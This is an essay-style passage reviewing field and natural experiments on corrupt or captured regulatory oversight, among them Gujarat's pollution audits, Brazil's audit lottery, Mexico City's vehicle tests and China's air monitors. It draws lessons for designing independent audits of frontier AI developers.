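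The Board's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board issued a closure warning or cut the plant's power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings under 1.5 times the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. Truthful audits therefore gave the worst polluters a good reason to clean up, but gave other plants very little reason to do so. If the Board had never punished anyone, better audits would probably have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

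In another experiment, which ran at the same time and included some of the same plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the Board chose itself. When it chose, the Board inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. In a simulation, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about the plants.

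Random assignment therefore seems useful for choosing inspectors but wasteful for choosing their targets. An AI regulator could investigate the models it finds suspicious and assign the investigators at random.

The simulation assumes, however, that the regulator uses its discretion to reduce pollution. An official who decides whom to inspect can also take bribes not to inspect, and a minister can order inspections of a rival's company. In a badly captured state, random inspections might be better even though they are more wasteful.

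### Turning readings into penalties

Continuous emissions monitors sit in a factory's chimney and transmit readings around the clock, so, as with China's automatic air monitors, nobody has to trust an inspector to write down the number. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier randomised trial by the same researchers in Gujarat, the monitors alone had no effect on pollution. This suggests that poor information was not the main obstacle. The law let the Board penalise plants only on the basis of samples collected in person, so a plant could transmit evidence of its own violations every day without risking a fine.

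Greenstone and colleagues then helped the Board to build a system in which the readings did lead to fines. Their experiment covered 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat, all of which had to install monitors. A lottery put 162 of them into a market for emissions and left 156 under the old limits. The Board capped total particle emissions from the plants in the market at 280 tons a month, and later at 170. It gave away permits for 80% of the cap and sold the rest, and plants could trade their permits. At the end of each four-to-six-week period, a plant needed one permit for every kilogram it had emitted.

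A plant with too few permits owed 200 rupees for each kilogram it had not covered, twice the maximum permit price. The Board deducted this from a deposit that plants had to pay in advance. Switching off the monitor did not help, because the rules filled gaps in the data with high values, which rose as more data went missing.

In the first period, two plants held too few permits to cover their emissions. One had emitted 4,716 kilograms and held permits for 1,456. It owed a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. It had also failed to pay its deposit, so the Board ordered it to close. The plant paid, and the Board let it reopen after two weeks. No official had to decide how serious the violation was, and anyone who knew the plant's emissions and permit holdings could check the fine.

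Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, and their emissions were 20–30% lower than those of plants under the old limits. Before the market opened, only 66% of the same plants had met those limits. These rates measure compliance with different rules, so the lower emissions are better evidence that the market worked. Greenstone and colleagues also estimate that the market cut the cost of achieving a given level of emissions by 11%.

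The same regulator had tolerated routine violations for years, yet it enforced the new rules almost without exception, probably because they left it few decisions to make and the first two fines convinced everyone else to comply. But the experiment changed the form of the limit, the penalty and the option to trade all at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of automatic fines.

The market was also slow to set up. The researchers first proposed it to Indian regulators in 2010, and it opened in 2019. In between, officials and researchers had to write technical standards for monitors, create a trading platform and train the plants' staff. Honest officials would not be enough in a state that lacks the capacity for such work.

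### Audits that villages knew were coming

Gujarat's regulator was at least willing to punish the worst offenders, whereas Indonesia's central government audit agency seldom sent anyone to court. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java, which he calls "a highly corrupt environment", that were about to build roads with government grants. The average project cost about $8,900. The agency normally audited about 4% of such projects, but Olken arranged for it to audit every project in 283 of the villages and told those villages before construction began. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

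To measure theft, Olken estimated what each road had really cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Since even honest builders lose some material, Olken built four short test roads to find out how much. Across all the villages, an average of 24% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by eight percentage points, or about $700 on an average project.

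The audits helped even though the villages could have planned to bribe the auditors, which would only have spread the stolen money among more people. Any such bribery was too limited to cancel the benefit, and this counts against the strong version of the claim. However, a few hundred dollars is little to share with a team of auditors who have to face a public meeting afterwards, so the result does not show that the same agency would have resisted a company offering millions.

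Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of spending was missing. The auditors mostly found faulty procedures and rarely proof of theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that they replaced one form of corruption with another that the audits were less likely to catch. If AI audits covered only test results, a developer might similarly turn to influencing which tests were chosen.

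Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending barely fell on average. The invitations reduced theft from wages, which workers had a personal reason to watch, but not theft of materials. The comment forms helped only where schools distributed them, because village officials could otherwise pass them to their supporters. The public would probably have even less personal reason to monitor AI developers, since few people would notice a skipped security test or lose anything from it straight away.

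### Licences for people who cannot drive

The experiments described so far tested reforms, whereas *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) tested whether people licensed under an existing system could drive. The researchers followed 822 people in Delhi as they applied for driving licences, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could earn a bonus for getting a licence quickly, another received free driving lessons, and a comparison group received neither. Once the applicants had their licences, the researchers gave them a surprise driving test.

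People offered the bonus got their licences 40% faster and at a 20% higher rate, according to a World Bank summary. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* reports that they were also more likely to have made illegal payments and to hold a licence without knowing how to drive. Applicants made the illegal payments to private agents, never directly to officials, and the agents could arrange for them to skip the driving test.

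Officials themselves created the demand for agents. Bertrand and colleagues found that examiners failed many applicants regardless of how well they drove, so even good drivers had a reason to pay an agent. Agents charged the same whether or not the customer could drive. This resembles Shleifer and Vishny's account of an official who sells permits, except that here officials also made the honest route unreliable.

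Delhi's licences come closest to the strong version of the claim, in which a certificate gives no information about safety. They may still have given some, because applicants who received lessons were also more likely to get a licence than the comparison group. The bonus group is the more worrying comparison for AI, because a developer racing to release a model also has a very large incentive for speed. Under a system like Delhi's, it could buy approval whether or not its model was safe. An investigator who looked only for payments from the developer to officials might find nothing, since a consultancy or law firm could act as the agent.

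But the experiment changed the applicants' incentives and did not change the licensing office, so its results do not show whether backchecks or random assignment of examiners would have fixed the system.

### Administrations that undid the monitoring

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt to reduce frequent absences among government nurses at rural health centres in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, in northern India. A local charity, Seva Mandir, recorded the nurses' attendance with machines that stamped the date and time. The district health administration agreed to cut the pay of nurses who were absent on more than half of the monitored days.

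At first the scheme worked very well, so the nurses evidently responded to the threat of losing pay. Then the local health administration began to let them claim more and more "exempt days", when they were supposedly on duty elsewhere. A nurse with enough exemptions could stay away and keep her full salary. Eighteen months after it began, the scheme had no effect.

Officials made the charity's records irrelevant by deciding which absences counted. They did not have to bribe the charity or tamper with its machines, and a backcheck would not have caught this because the records were accurate.

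Dhaliwal and Hanna found a milder version of the problem in Karnataka, in southern India, where the state government put fingerprint readers in public health centres. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2017) reports that attendance among medical staff rose by about 15%, though doctors' attendance did not improve. The government had asked for the system and now knew exactly who was absent, but it was reluctant to use the data to enforce its own rules on leave and pay because it feared conflict with its staff. This was ordinary political pressure, and a government might show the same reluctance towards an AI developer it feared driving abroad.

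### What separated success from failure

The reforms differed more in what happened after a bad result than in the quality of their measurements. Measurement quality does not explain which reforms worked, since Rajasthan's time stamps and Karnataka's fingerprints were harder to dispute than a smoke sample from a factory in Gujarat.

| Setting | What a bad result led to | Who could excuse the offender | Outcome |
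|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Closure or a power cut, mainly for extreme pollution | The Board | More truthful audits, and less pollution from the dirtiest plants |
| Gujarat monitors alone | Nothing, because the law did not accept the readings | Nobody needed to | No effect |
| Surat market | A fine set by formula and taken from a deposit | The Board, by granting extra permits | Emissions down 20–30% |
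| Village roads in Java | Public disgrace, and rarely prosecution | Nobody, once the auditors had read out the findings | Missing spending down 8 percentage points |
| Nurses in Rajasthan | A pay cut | Local health officials, by granting exempt days | An early gain that disappeared |
| Health centres in Karnataka | Loss of leave or pay, on paper | The state government, by not applying its rules | A partial gain, none of it among doctors |

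Enforcement can work even when the regulator has the power to excuse offenders. Surat's regulator had that power too, and used it when the market reopened after India's COVID-19 lockdown. Many plants were still shut and sending no data, so the rules assigned them high emissions that they had not produced. The regulator accepted their complaint and gave them extra permits, without which 37 plants would have been in violation. Greenstone and colleagues put compliance over the whole experiment at 97%, even with those permits left out.

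The Board's exemption covered a single event that everyone could see, whereas officials in Rajasthan exempted nurses one at a time, for reasons outsiders could not easily check. AI rules will also need exemptions, for example for urgent security fixes or classified work. A regulator could publish the number of exemptions it grants each month and the reasons for them. Doing so in Rajasthan would at least have revealed the trend before the scheme collapsed.

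Another possible explanation is that nurses and doctors worked for the state, while factories did not. Governments may find it easier to punish outsiders than their own staff. If that explains the difference, a government might treat a developer it regards as a national champion more like the doctors than the factories. The six settings differ in too many ways to show whether this explanation is right.

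The experiments probably also give too hopeful a picture of what regulators will do. A regulator that wants to protect polluters has little reason to let economists assign auditors at random, so the agencies that agree to such experiments are likely to be better than average. Agreement is no guarantee of this, as Rajasthan shows. Still, the Gujarat results show what a fairly willing regulator can achieve in a country with substantial corruption, and are much weaker evidence about what would happen under an unwilling one.

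In the audit experiment, the researchers also did much of the work that a corrupt state might do badly. They assigned the auditors, raised the money for the central pool and hired the colleges that did the backchecks. After the first year, the Board received only summaries that did not identify individual auditors. The researchers kept the chance of bribing the checker, which is part of the collusion condition in the economic models, close to zero. The experiment shows that auditors respond to honest oversight, but not whether a state like Gujarat can provide it without outside help.

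On 23 January 2015 Gujarat's Board adopted random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that the state was also setting up a second emissions market in Ahmedabad, while neighbouring Maharashtra was developing one for sulphur dioxide. Adoption is encouraging, but it does not show that the reforms still work. Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. Their experiment lasted two years, and the scheme in Rajasthan failed in eighteen months.

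### How far the results carry over to AI

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a second measurement was a good guide to the truth. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but Duflo and colleagues could look for a pattern across more than a thousand pairs of readings. A second team can check some parts of an AI audit in a similar way, such as who opened the files containing a model, how much computation a training run used, or whether the auditor ran the agreed tests.

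It is harder to repeat a judgement about whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. If the first team finds no danger and the second does, the first may have taken a bribe, or the second may have written better prompts. The developer may also have changed the model in between. A government could reduce the last problem by requiring the developer to keep an exact copy of the tested model, but disputes about the teams' skill would remain.

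Those disputes make Gujarat's accuracy bonus, which rewarded auditors for matching the backcheck, risky to copy for AI audits. If auditors of AI earned more for agreeing with a second team, their safest strategy would be to run the usual tests and report the usual result. An auditor who reported an unfamiliar danger could lose money. Paying for evidence that others can reproduce would be better, though someone would still have to decide which evidence qualifies.

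The small number of frontier developers also makes bad auditors harder to identify. Suppose one AI auditor falsely passes 29% of the models it assesses, like the auditors under Gujarat's old rules, and another falsely passes 5%, roughly the rate under the new ones. Each does ten audits a year, and a government backchecks two of each auditor's ten. Even if backchecks always reveal the truth, they will find a false pass by the worse auditor in only about half of all years. Backchecking all ten raises this to 97%, but it also finds at least one false pass by the better auditor in 40% of years. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to count false passes over several years, or backcheck every audit and investigate each false pass closely.

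Random assignment also works best with plenty of auditors. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat in each year of the experiment. Few organisations can test frontier models, and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. For complicated work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. Assigning AI auditors centrally would involve the same trade-off, since a longer assignment gives the auditor more time to learn but also gives the developer more time to win the auditor over.

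An audit that costs less than the necessary laboratory work is probably false, and this warning sign from Gujarat can be checked without repeating any tests. An AI regulator could likewise compare an auditor's fee with the cost of the computing and staff time needed for the promised tests. This would catch the cheapest frauds, but not a well-funded auditor who has agreed to run tests that will miss the problem.

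The comparison is weakest on the sums of money involved. The plants in the audit experiment were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million invested in each, and a flat fee of $900 was attractive to their auditors. A frontier developer could offer an auditor a job worth many years of such fees. Surat's deposits are a more promising model than its fines, because a regulator that already holds the money does not have to win it in court. But most plants in Surat deposited only 200,000 rupees, or a few thousand dollars. In the earlier example of collusion over a $40 million false pass, the penalties needed to total $200 million. A deposit that large would be useful only if the government were willing to keep it.

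The government lost almost nothing by closing one of Surat's 162 plants for two weeks, and the closure made the threat credible to the other 161. A country with two or three frontier developers would lose more by closing one to deter the others.

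## Natural experiments with audits, vehicle tests and automatic monitors

A natural experiment occurs when an event that researchers did not arrange, such as a lottery or a deadline, puts some people under a new rule and leaves similar people under the old one. Researchers can then compare the two groups almost as if they had run a trial themselves.

In the Gujarat audit experiment, economists assigned the auditors, raised the money and hired the backcheckers. Governments in Brazil, Mexico, the United States and China ran their own audits, vehicle tests and air monitors without that help and on a far larger scale, so their records are a better guide to what a state can sustain on its own.

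### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government set up an audit office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), because corruption was widespread among the local officials who spent federal money on schools, clinics and sanitation. The CGU picked the municipalities to audit in public draws held alongside the national lottery, and invited journalists and political parties to watch. It picked 26 municipalities in the first draw, one from each state, and 50 or 60 in each later draw. Only the largest cities were exempt. By February 2015 the CGU had audited 1,949 of Brazil's roughly 5,500 municipalities.

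It also chose at random which projects to inspect, so auditors could not steer an inspection away from a theft. Teams of 10 to 15 spent a week or two in each municipality. The auditors were hired through competitive examinations and earned high salaries, much as Becker and Stigler would have advised. Their reports went to federal prosecutors and the local council, and the CGU posted a summary online. A mayor who wanted a false report would have had to bribe a team of strangers within a fortnight. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, found no sign that auditors took bribes or went easy on mayors with powerful allies.

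Some municipalities were drawn in the audit lottery more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities having their first audit with others in the same state and draw that had been audited before. Auditors found about 8% fewer corrupt acts, such as payments to firms that existed only on paper, in the previously audited municipalities, but no clear difference in ordinary mismanagement.

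An 8% fall still leaves a lot of corruption. The average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal money, and Avis and colleagues estimate that officials diverted about 30% of it. On those figures, an earlier audit saved about 355,000 reais a year, but officials still diverted more than 4 million. The true effect was probably somewhat larger, because mayors who had not yet been audited had often heard about an audit nearby.

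Mayors seem to have been deterred more by the risk of prosecution than by the risk of losing votes. Brazilian mayors cannot serve more than two terms in a row, but Avis and colleagues did not detect a weaker effect of audits on second-term mayors, who could not seek immediate re-election. An audit also raised the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction of a mayor by about 20%. The increase came mostly from municipalities with their own judicial district, where it was 35%. In their model, fitted to the data, the legal consequences of getting caught account for 72% of the fall in corruption. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the direct comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a substantial role for elections.

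Local radio carried the news to voters and to other mayors. About a third of municipalities had an AM station. Ferraz and Finan compared first-term mayors audited before the 2004 elections with those audited afterwards. Where auditors had reported two corrupt violations, an audit before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 points if the municipality had one local station. Radio also helped mayors whose auditors found no corruption, and an audit before the election raised their chances by 17 points.

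Avis and colleagues found that each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with AM radio, but had no detectable effect in those without local media. They repeat a story from an activist's blog about the mayor of São Bento, who supposedly left town in a small plane after the radio announced that the federal police had arrested the mayor of a neighbouring municipality.

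Brazil's experience is evidence against the strong version of the claim, since audits reduced theft in a country where officials were diverting nearly a third of the money. But Avis and colleagues cite research that ranks the CGU among the most autonomous and least politicised agencies in the federal government, and it could hand its findings to police and judges who were willing to act on them. The audits needed honesty in a few federal bodies and courts, which a national corruption score barely measures. Even with these bodies in place, Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior local bureaucrats stayed in office after audits had produced strong evidence of corruption.

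An AI audit office could be cleaner than the government around it in the same way. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office could audit all of them and use the lottery to decide which of their claims to check. Prosecutions would be harder to imitate, as with Surat's plant closure, because a government can do without one mayor in 5,500 more easily than one of a few frontier developers.

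### How technicians in Mexico City cheated a computer

In 1990, Mexico City began requiring every vehicle to take an emissions test twice a year. By 2003, its Federal District had 80 licensed test centres, nearly all of them private. The government required the centres to buy approved equipment and software, run cameras with a public video feed and admit unannounced inspectors. A computer read the exhaust gases directly, so staff could not type in a false result.

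Technicians did, however, type in the car's registration details, so one who took a bribe could connect a clean "donor" car to the machine and enter the details of the customer's dirty one. In 2002 undercover reporters took a car with excessive emissions to seven randomly selected centres. Six gave them a certificate in return for a "tip" of $5 to $40.

Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, worked out how to detect donor cars from the official records of 1.6 million vehicles. Two readings from one car are usually closer together than readings from two different cars. If a technician uses a donor car twice in a row, the records will show, for example, an old pick-up and a new saloon with nearly identical emissions. For each centre, Oliva estimated an equation of this form:

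$$r_t = \gamma\, r_{t-1} + \beta x_t + e_t$$

Here $r_t$ is a test's emissions reading, $r_{t-1}$ is the previous reading on the same equipment, and $e_t$ is the error term. $x_t$ is everything else that should predict emissions, such as the car's make, age and mileage, and the readings in neighbouring lanes. At an honest centre, $\gamma$ should be zero, because the previous car's emissions don't help predict this one's.

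The estimates of $\gamma$ differed significantly from zero at 63 of the 80 centres, whereas chance alone would have produced about four at the 5% significance level Oliva used. Two other patterns also suggested donor cars. Consecutive readings were most alike when the tests were less than five minutes apart, as would happen if nobody had stopped to swap the cars. A car's age also predicted its recorded emissions less accurately at the suspicious centres, presumably because many of the readings came from other cars.

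Oliva used a further model of drivers' choices to estimate that at least 9.6% of old-car owners paid a bribe, typically about $20, when the official test cost $16. Cheating was blatant, but stopping it might not have been worth the expense. Oliva roughly calculated that ending it and charging more for retests would have brought health benefits of $1.5 million and cost car owners $3.7 million.

Oliva could detect the cheating without an honest inspector because the centres' computers had already sent every reading to the local environment ministry. The ministry could have looked for the same patterns, but its 2004 report focused on engine tampering by drivers, which Oliva thinks was no longer the main form of cheating.

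An AI regulator could likewise collect auditors' full test logs instead of a one-page verdict. If the logs for two unrelated models contained long runs of identical answers, the auditor had probably tested only one of them. The method would work best at first, because auditors who learned of it could alter the copied answers to make the logs less alike.

### Lenient garages in New York

In New York State, private garages also test cars, but their customers rarely bribe anyone. The state fixes the price of a test, and a garage can earn far more from a loyal customer's repairs. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations from 2007 to 2010 and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

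A station's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since 93% of cars passed, this increase amounts to slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

The number of competitors near each station was not random, so busy neighbourhoods might have higher pass rates for some other reason. However, some stations test only one organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's cars, so customers have no influence there. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of competitors nearby.

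Competition also had little effect on cars that were harder to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before the test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks, which finish only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two unfinished checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made this method harder to use on them. Each competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

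In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues also cite studies of California, Mexico City and New York which estimate that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass. That range is too wide to show whether Mexico City was worse. But state corruption is an unlikely cause of the leniency in California and New York, which favours the design version of the claim.

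In theory, competition between corrupt certifiers lowers the price of a false pass. New York's garages became more lenient even without bribes, because each feared losing customers to other garages. If AI developers paid their own auditors, the auditors would face the same pressure, possibly more strongly. A garage that fails a car risks one customer among hundreds, while an auditor with three frontier developers as clients might risk a third of its income. A regulator could remove that risk by assigning the auditors, but cleaner courts and better-paid civil servants would not.

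Unlike drivers, who only need the sticker, an AI developer that sells to banks or hospitals might want an auditor whose approval those customers trust. If enough buyers could tell strict auditors from lenient ones, competition might even improve the audits. New York's experience doesn't show how strong this effect would be, because drivers there gained nothing from choosing a strict garage.

### China's automatic air monitors

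Chinese city leaders are judged partly on air quality, and their own environmental bureaus used to report the readings. From 2014 the central government switched the cities to automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reports from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations. The air was unlikely to change on the day of the switch, so a sudden jump in reported pollution would mean officials had been under-reporting it.

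Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, immediately rose by 35% and stayed up. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) estimated an increase in more than 70% of the 123 cities, though only 33 estimates were statistically significant on their own. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, so the earlier false figures had probably kept some people from protecting themselves.

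In a 2020 version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues reported that under-reporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. This pattern fits manipulation better than a difference between instruments, which might also have raised the readings, but probably by a similar amount everywhere. The same officials worked in the same cities before and after the switch, and they reported more pollution afterwards because they could no longer write down the number themselves.

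But city bureaus still ran the stations. Officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings fell suspiciously low.

The central government responded in 2016 by handing nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It selected the firms and covered their costs, so cities could no longer choose or pay the people who monitored them. This was close to the reform that the Gujarat experiment supported, but *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) argues that many cities got around it.

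The six firms also sold equipment and services to local governments, which ran additional monitors of their own. Fisman and colleagues studied cities and firms that did business with each other at some point from 2015 to 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city gave a contract in any given quarter to the firm running its national stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms. The chance had been 12.5% before the reform. Once such a contract was in place, the stations reported less pollution while satellite estimates did not change. Cities also took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, this undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in those cities.

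Yang (2026), in *Discussion of Strategic Capture of Monitors*, raises several doubts. Fisman and colleagues averaged the satellite figures over a 10-kilometre radius around each station, so they could miss a real improvement right beside the station. A city might hire the firm that already runs its stations for convenience. The contracts were also small compared with what a firm would lose if the central government caught it cheating.

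Convenience does not explain all of the evidence, because contracts increased only in cities whose leaders were 57 or younger and therefore still eligible for promotion. An older leader would have found the local firm just as convenient. But Yang's point about satellites is good, and some of the fall in readings may have been real and very local. Yang also argues that the reform was useful even if Fisman and colleagues are right, because cities could no longer falsify their readings without giving anyone a contract.

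In Linfen, a city in the northern province of Shanxi, bureau officials and staff of the monitoring firm blocked air inlets and sprayed water on sensors, which cut the readings by 30–50%. The authorities detained 16 people in 2018. A court sentenced the bureau's former director to two years in prison, and the firm lost its qualification to run monitors.

For AI, assigning auditors centrally and paying them from a public fund would therefore not be enough. A developer could still give its assigned auditor a consulting contract, free computing power or early access to a commercial product. Brundage and colleagues already call for auditors to disclose financial ties. The Chinese evidence supports going further and banning side business between an auditor and a developer during the assignment and for some years afterwards. The drawback is that the few organisations able to test frontier models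 may depend on such work.

### True readings that mislead

Officials can also mislead a higher authority without falsifying readings. In 2003 China's central government began using several hundred water-quality stations to help decide local officials' promotions. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* explains that a station detects only pollution from upstream, so officials had a reason to be strict with factories just upstream of a station and neglect those downstream. Yang mentions a 2024 study which found that automatic air monitors likewise concentrated clean-up near them.

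A frontier developer could respond to automatic tests in the same way. If a regulator ran the same 500 questions about biological weapons on every model, the developer could train its model to refuse those questions while paying less attention to others. The recorded score would be accurate, but the model might be no safer.

Local officials can also switch off a monitor when they expect high pollution. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US air monitors for suspicious gaps in their data. It found clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas that appeared to sample less when officials expected high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less on days with a pollution alert. Surat's emissions market dealt with this problem by filling gaps with high values. An AI regulator could similarly treat missing logs as a violation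 unless the developer could explain them.

### What a machine could record about AI

Frontier developers do most of their work on computers, so software could record much of what an auditor would want to know.

| Question | What could be recorded automatically | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation did a training run use? | Hours of chip use and electricity consumption | Whether several smaller runs were really one large one |
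| Who can copy the model? | Every attempt to open or move its files | Whether an unusual transfer was theft or maintenance |
| Is the model on sale the one the auditor tested? | A digital fingerprint of the model's files | Whether an update is big enough to need new tests |
| How did the model do on the agreed tests? | Its answers and scores | Whether the tests cover the most important dangers |
| Would managers listen to the safety team? | The dates of warnings and decisions | Whether staff felt free to object |
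| Is the model safe enough to release? | Very little | Almost everything |

A developer could use the AI equivalent of a donor car by submitting a cautious version of its model for testing and then selling a less cautious one. The computer would score the answers correctly, but the regulator would attach the score to the wrong model. The fingerprint is a defence against this swap because it is a short code calculated from the model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. But somebody would still need access to the developer's servers to confirm that they were running the file with that code. Proposals to monitor AI chips have the same weakness if the owner of the chips also controls the meter.

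Automatic records would help most in a state where inspectors take bribes, because they leave inspectors fewer facts to falsify. They would not protect the decisions in the table's last column. As in Mexico City, people who wanted to cheat would concentrate on the decisions that humans still made, such as which tests to run.

Moving decisions to a higher level of government can also reduce local influence. In 2016 China moved control of environmental enforcement from counties to cities. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* concludes that this can reduce air pollution, more likely by weakening the influence of local elites than by improving resources. If so, the counties' main problem was closer to capture than to a lack of capacity.

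Higher authorities in Brazil and China could make up for dishonest local officials because they wanted accurate information. Brazil's federal government wanted to protect its own money, and China's leaders had declared a "war on pollution" in 2013. Neither case shows that a central government would accept the same scrutiny of itself. A government protecting a national champion could ignore the readings.

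Publishing the readings immediately would make them harder to ignore. China publishes its stations' air-quality data hourly, and Fisman and colleagues could compare them with satellite estimates that no city controlled. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing by outsiders, which is possible once a model is on sale but not while the developer keeps it for its own use.

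## Comparisons across countries

Each of the field and natural experiments took place within one country, where the groups compared had much the same courts, press and civil service. To find out whether a lower baseline of honesty makes oversight worse, researchers have to compare countries. Such comparisons are weaker evidence, because countries that differ in corruption also differ in wealth, education and many other ways. Some comparisons of building collapses, factory conditions and company accounts are still useful.

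### Deaths in earthquakes

An earthquake may test a building decades after its inspectors retired. Each stage of construction hides the one before it, so nobody can see how much steel a column contains once the concrete has set. Ambraseys and Bilham (2011), in *Corruption kills*, argue that this helps builders who leave out expensive structural parts and bribe inspectors to overlook it.

In 2010 a magnitude 7 earthquake in Haiti killed tens of thousands of people, or as many as 300,000 by some estimates. An earthquake of the same magnitude in New Zealand that year killed nobody. Haiti is more corrupt than New Zealand, but it is also much poorer, and poor people often build with weak materials even when nobody takes a bribe. To adjust for income, Ambraseys and Bilham plotted countries' scores on the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), which then ran from 0 to 10, against income per person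 and drew a line through the points to show the expected score at each income. A country that scores 3 when its expected score is 4 is more corrupt than its income suggests.

About 83% of deaths from collapsing buildings between 1980 and 2010 occurred in countries that were more corrupt than their income predicted. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people in earthquake zones live in those countries. If 80% of them do, then 83% of deaths is close to what population alone would predict.

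A few disasters also dominate the total. Collapsing buildings killed roughly 550,000 people over the three decades, and Haiti's earthquake accounts for about 15% of those deaths even on a low estimate. Death tolls also depend on luck, since an earthquake on a winter night can kill two to five times as many people as one on a summer morning. The relevant measure is how corrupt a country was when its buildings went up, but the CPI began only in 1995, so Ambraseys and Bilham had to assume that earlier corruption was similar. They concede that their correlation does not separate corruption from poverty and that their figures have "no predictive value".

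*Public sector corruption and major earthquakes* (Escaleras, Anbarci and Register, 2007) is a more careful comparison. It analyses 344 earthquakes between 1975 and 2003 and finds more deaths in more corrupt countries, after adjusting for each earthquake's magnitude and distance from population centres, how often the country has earthquakes, and how developed it is. The finding also held when the analysis allowed for corruption being partly a result of the other factors in the model.

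The 344 earthquakes struck only 42 countries, according to the study's working version, *Public Sector Corruption and Natural Disasters* (2006). National corruption changes slowly, so the study has closer to 42 independent observations of it than 344. Causation may also run in both directions. Escaleras and Register (2016) argue in *Public Sector Corruption and Natural Hazards* that disasters can make a country more corrupt.

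Based on these studies, corruption likely weakens building inspection, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Building inspection resembles frontier AI oversight in one respect, since a false certificate can go unnoticed for years until a rare event exposes it. But a badly built apartment block mostly kills people in the country where the inspector took the bribe, while an unsafe AI model could harm people anywhere. Other countries therefore have more reason to care whether a developer's home state inspects it honestly.

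### Private auditors where the state is weak

A multinational company that doubts the inspectors in a supplier's country can send its own auditors. *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) analysed 44,383 audits that one auditing firm carried out at 21,836 factories in 47 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, excessive hours, unsafe conditions and pay below the minimum wage, and recorded an average of 6.4 per audit.

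Toffel and colleagues measured the freedom of the press, which helps expose corruption, but did not use a corruption index. After adjusting for national income, industry and the auditors' training, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in press freedom was associated with 1.7 fewer violations. An equivalent increase in the strength of labour laws was associated with 0.4 fewer. The number of international campaigning groups in a country made no clear difference.

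Fewer recorded violations can mean better factories or more lenient auditors, and the payment records suggest that leniency played some part. Auditors from the same firm recorded 2.0 more violations when the foreign buyer paid for the audit than when the factory did. That gap is slightly larger than the one associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in press freedom. The payer was not randomly assigned, so the gap may arise because factories that pay for their own audits are better run. Given the Gujarat experiment, however, leniency seems at least as likely an explanation, and it would support the design version of the claim about corruption.

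Differences between countries accounted for only about 8% of the variation in violations. That share is low partly because nearly two-thirds of the audits took place in China. Still, a national average would have been a poor guide to violations at any particular factory.

National differences were much larger among the suppliers of the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP). In *Production goes global, compliance stays local* (2015), Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues compared the latest audits of 137 factories that HP had audited at least twice, and divided the factories' 12 countries into three groups. The compliance figures in the table are the unadjusted average share of checklist items on which auditors found no violation.

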